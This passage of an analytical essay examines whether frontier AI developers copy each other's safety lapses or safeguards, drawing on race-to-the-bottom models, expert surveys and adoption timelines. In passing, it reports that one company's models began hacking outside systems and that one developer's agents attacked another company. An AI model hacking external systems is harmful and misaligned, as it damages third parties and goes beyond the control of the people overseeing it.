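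*Mutual visibility* raises the estimate for public conduct. Italian firms discounted a survey figure about an anonymous class of competitors, while AI developers can read a rival's announcement within minutes. Six large companies also share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, although Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that few details are public. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a modelling study, finds that seeing rivals' capabilities, rather than their conduct, can calm a race if the developers turn out to be far apart, or intensify it if they turn out to be close.

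*Staff moving between companies* push the estimate up, mainly for practices that outsiders can't see. The evidence comes from other industries, where directors and lawyers probably spread the backdating of stock options from company to company. AI developers compete for staff, and Felstead cites a report that Meta hired an Apple executive with a pay package of more than $200 million. Recruits can bring careful habits as well as careless ones, so this difference doesn't favour either.

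*Secrecy about internal models* lowers the estimate for anything that happens before release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Until then, rivals had no public lapse to copy. Secrecy can still worsen a race by making firms suspicious of each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that see each other's progress only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks away build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that firms also push further into danger when they learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped.

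*Cross-border rivalry* probably makes frontier developers respond more strongly when a rival speeds up and less strongly when it holds back. European firms responded to news about AI investment at home and showed no reliable response to news from abroad, but most sell locally, while frontier developers compete worldwide. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that countries as well as companies face pressure not to slow down alone, and Amodei's plan depends on the American lead over China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between the United States and China, though it allows that private companies and smaller states may be players too.

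*Legal minimums* lower the estimate for lapses, because no law-abiding developer can follow a leader below them. They also affect all developers at once, which can make imitation look stronger than it is. American minimums are low. Basu describes the White House accord as a one-page pact that is "deliberately light-touch", and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers resent not being able to read the voluntary framework for government review of frontier models.

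The estimates from ordinary firms are probably too low for conduct that rivals can see and too high for conduct that they can't. This is an inference, because measuring a reaction slope for frontier developers would take many comparable episodes, and they have produced only a few.

### The race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of the feared race to the bottom. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each has an incentive to finish first "by skimping on safety precautions if need be".

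In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

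Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the gain from winning is se. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster in the one race in n that it would have won anyway, or ε/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

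se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

(If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.) With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 makes two teams completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams to 60%. The risk for two teams with full enmity rises from 50% to 67% if they know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is barely ahead cuts its precautions to stay there.

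The formula describes where the teams end up, whereas the five-premise argument concerns what happens after one of them lapses. The model can also be used to calculate that, although Armstrong and colleagues don't report the result. The calculation fixes one team's safety in a two-team race, with μ = 1, e = 1 and capabilities unknown, and finds the other team's best response.

| First team's safety | Second team's best response | Chance of disaster |
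|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 82% | 12% |

If the first team abandons all precautions, the second cuts its own by 17 points, a third of the first team's cut. The lapse is disastrous mainly because the reckless team usually wins. The second team's imitation adds little to the danger.

Without using a formal model, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which "all agents would be better off if they could all cooperate" but each expects to gain by defecting. Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make products safe. Askell and colleagues argue that these reasons are weaker in AI, because customers can't judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on other people, and a catastrophe could cost more than any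 company can pay. They expect cooperation to be likelier when developers trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if a rival defects, gain little by defecting, and all suffer if everyone defects.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, described the same trap when he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect building the technology to leave them worse off. When asked why, Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

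Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When they assumed practical countermeasures, their estimate fell to 10% or less. These are forecasts, so they cannot confirm the mechanism.

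The case is weakest on the value of being first. Askell and colleagues concede that later entrants often do better because they learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that two firms may each hold back, hoping the other will release its model first and reveal whether the technology is safe. They also list reasons to expect a strong first-mover advantage in AI: users' data improves the model, customers find it costly to switch, and a company's best internal model can help build the next one.

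### The race to the top

Anthropic says it competes at the frontier because powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and safety-minded developers should be among the leaders. It also hopes that rivals will have to match its safety practices, which it calls a race to the top. This could happen through recruits who, by Amodei's account, tell other companies about Anthropic's practices.

Even the model usually used to illustrate the race to the bottom supports this view. In the table above, when one team commits to complete safety, its rival raises its own safety from 50% to 82%, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly conclude that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, the others should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

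Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less optimistic. The paper models three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same limit on the computing power they use for research, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

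The two models reach different results partly because they assume different sources of danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so everyone is safe if a careful team wins. Gan assumes that every company's models are dangerous throughout the race, so a careful company cannot protect itself from a careless one. Gan's assumption seems closer to current conditions, since one developer's agents have already attacked another company. But the numbers in Gan's model come from a scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show how hard real developers race.

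Fudenberg and Koh identify when self-interest alone could produce restraint. In their model, danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed as safety research advances. Suppose that the risk of disaster per year is constant above the threshold. Two firms do better by keeping to the threshold than by racing forever if that risk is greater than

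(1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If racing makes profits grow by 40% a year, and safety progresses at half the fastest possible speed of AI development, the annual hazard must exceed 20% before restraint is more profitable than racing. Companies that care only about profit would therefore accept a very dangerous race.

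At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A leader's public example could do the most good at these levels, because it could change those expectations. But in the cautious equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, only the leader waits, while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. Developers that trail the leader may therefore not copy its pause.

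The race to the top also needs commitments that rivals believe, and in 2026 Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause. Its presence in the race also adds risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team that behaves like the other two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's strategy makes the race safer only if the company is different enough, and influential enough, to outweigh the extra competition.

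### Law, customers and shared shocks

Sceptics expect AI developers to behave alike because the same laws, customers and events act on all of them. Askell and colleagues are not sceptics, but they make the same central point about drug companies, which also gain from being first to market yet have not raced to the bottom on safety. They argue that this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces "jointly raise the 'bottom' on product safety". If so, copying among AI developers is the wrong thing to look for, and governments should work on minimum safety standards.

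Companies' written commitments fit this view, since a summit deadline explains most of the safety frameworks and the Pentagon's interest in AI could explain the looser rules on military use. Product launches fit it less well, because no law required Google and Anthropic to release the chatbots they had been holding back.

Existing American rules also do little to slow the race. Gan notes that the White House accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before by going faster. Even a rule that made every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the model's starting level, would cut the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. Drug companies, by contrast, face a regulator that can refuse to approve a product, so a sceptic who relies on the comparison with medicines is mostly describing what AI law could do.

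### Whether a lapse outruns a safeguard

The fourth premise, that developers copy unsafe practices faster than safe ones, has little direct support. Studies of ordinary firms did not compare how fast the two spread. Players in the laboratory race tended to match their opponent's last move, whether Safe or Unsafe, which gives no reason to expect a difference. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated four strategies to interpret these results. When the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. In a population that plays this way, safe behavior spreads as readily as unsafe behavior.

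The premise is plausible for lapses that save money and need nobody's consent. A developer can shorten its tests on its own and save money the same week. Longer tests cost money, and a joint slowdown also carries legal risk. Felstead explains that competition law may treat an agreement among rivals to limit output as an offence, and that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop companies from cooperating on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what companies could do together. The premise does not hold for every unsafe practice, since rules on military use loosened slowly.

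Even if the first four premises were true, the fifth would not follow, because a safeguard doesn't have to spread by imitation. In the illustrative parcel industry with strong copying, two carriers take 4.3 months on average to follow carrier A, which brings adoption to half the industry. Under a deadline, seven AI developers adopted a safeguard within 15 days. The best reply in the argument's defense is that a deadline takes time to prepare. The Seoul promise gave companies nearly nine months to publish their frameworks, and a fast lapse could have reached half the industry in that time. The argument is therefore strongest when governments don't expect the lapse.

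Rivals might also wait to see what happens to the company that lapsed. In the model of Choi and colleagues, firms race to release too early when the technology is only moderately likely to be unsafe. When it is more likely to be unsafe, they start to wait for each other, and when the risk is high enough neither releases early. This restraint depends on learning from a mistake that the releasing firm can undo. A modest accident can warn the others, but nobody could learn from an irreversible catastrophe.

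### Four kinds of practice, four speeds

How quickly a practice spreads among developers probably depends more on what it costs and whether rivals can see it than on whether it is safe. The times below are rough ranges, and the last column shows how much of each estimate is a guess.

| Practice | First rival follows | Most developers follow | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and visible, such as a public pledge or a dropped ban | Hours to about five months | A year or more, unless a deadline or law intervenes | Dates of policies and statements from AI developers | That the leader caused the followers to act |
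| Cheap and hidden, such as cutting internal tests short | Months, if the news leaks | Unknown | Secret backdating of stock options; about a year for product details to leak in other industries | Every time given for AI |
| Costly and visible, such as a new kind of product or resident outside evaluators | Seven weeks to four months, usually in a reduced form | About a year for products; unknown for evaluators | Launch dates of chatbots and agents; OpenAI's agreements with evaluators | How long a developer would need if it had not already started |
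| Costly and hidden, such as protecting model weights or monitoring agents used inside the company | Probably years, without an outside check | Perhaps never | Five to ten years for half the firms in older industries to adopt major equipment | Every time given for AI |

The short adoption times for easy, visible practices come mostly from statements, such as the endorsements of a slowdown, rather than actions. A lapse that is easy and public, such as dropping a written safeguard, could spread in a few months, but because it is public, customers, employees and governments could object before the rest of the industry follows.

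Practices that are cheap to adopt and hidden from rivals are the most worrying, because many safety lapses are of this kind. They should spread slowly by imitation, since rivals can see little to copy. But if each developer suspects that the others are cutting their tests, all of them could do the same within weeks, without a leader and without seeing anyone else's lapse, much as beliefs about competitors changed firms' plans in the survey experiments. Outsiders would find it hard to detect this or to say who started it.

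Costly, visible practices can spread quickly when rivals are already doing similar work, as Google and OpenAI must have been when Anthropic announced its computer-operating agent. A developer that starts from nothing might take much longer, since the imitators Mansfield studied usually needed much of the time the innovator had taken. A costly, visible safety practice may arrive quickly but in a weaker form, as OpenAI's embedded evaluators did.

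Costly safeguards that outsiders can't see are the least likely to spread by imitation. A developer that spends heavily on monitoring its internal agents gets little credit from customers who can't see the work, and a rival that skips it faces no visible penalty. Outside evaluators with enough access could change this by making the practice visible, as auditors did for environmental management. If they published their findings, rivals would also see what to copy.
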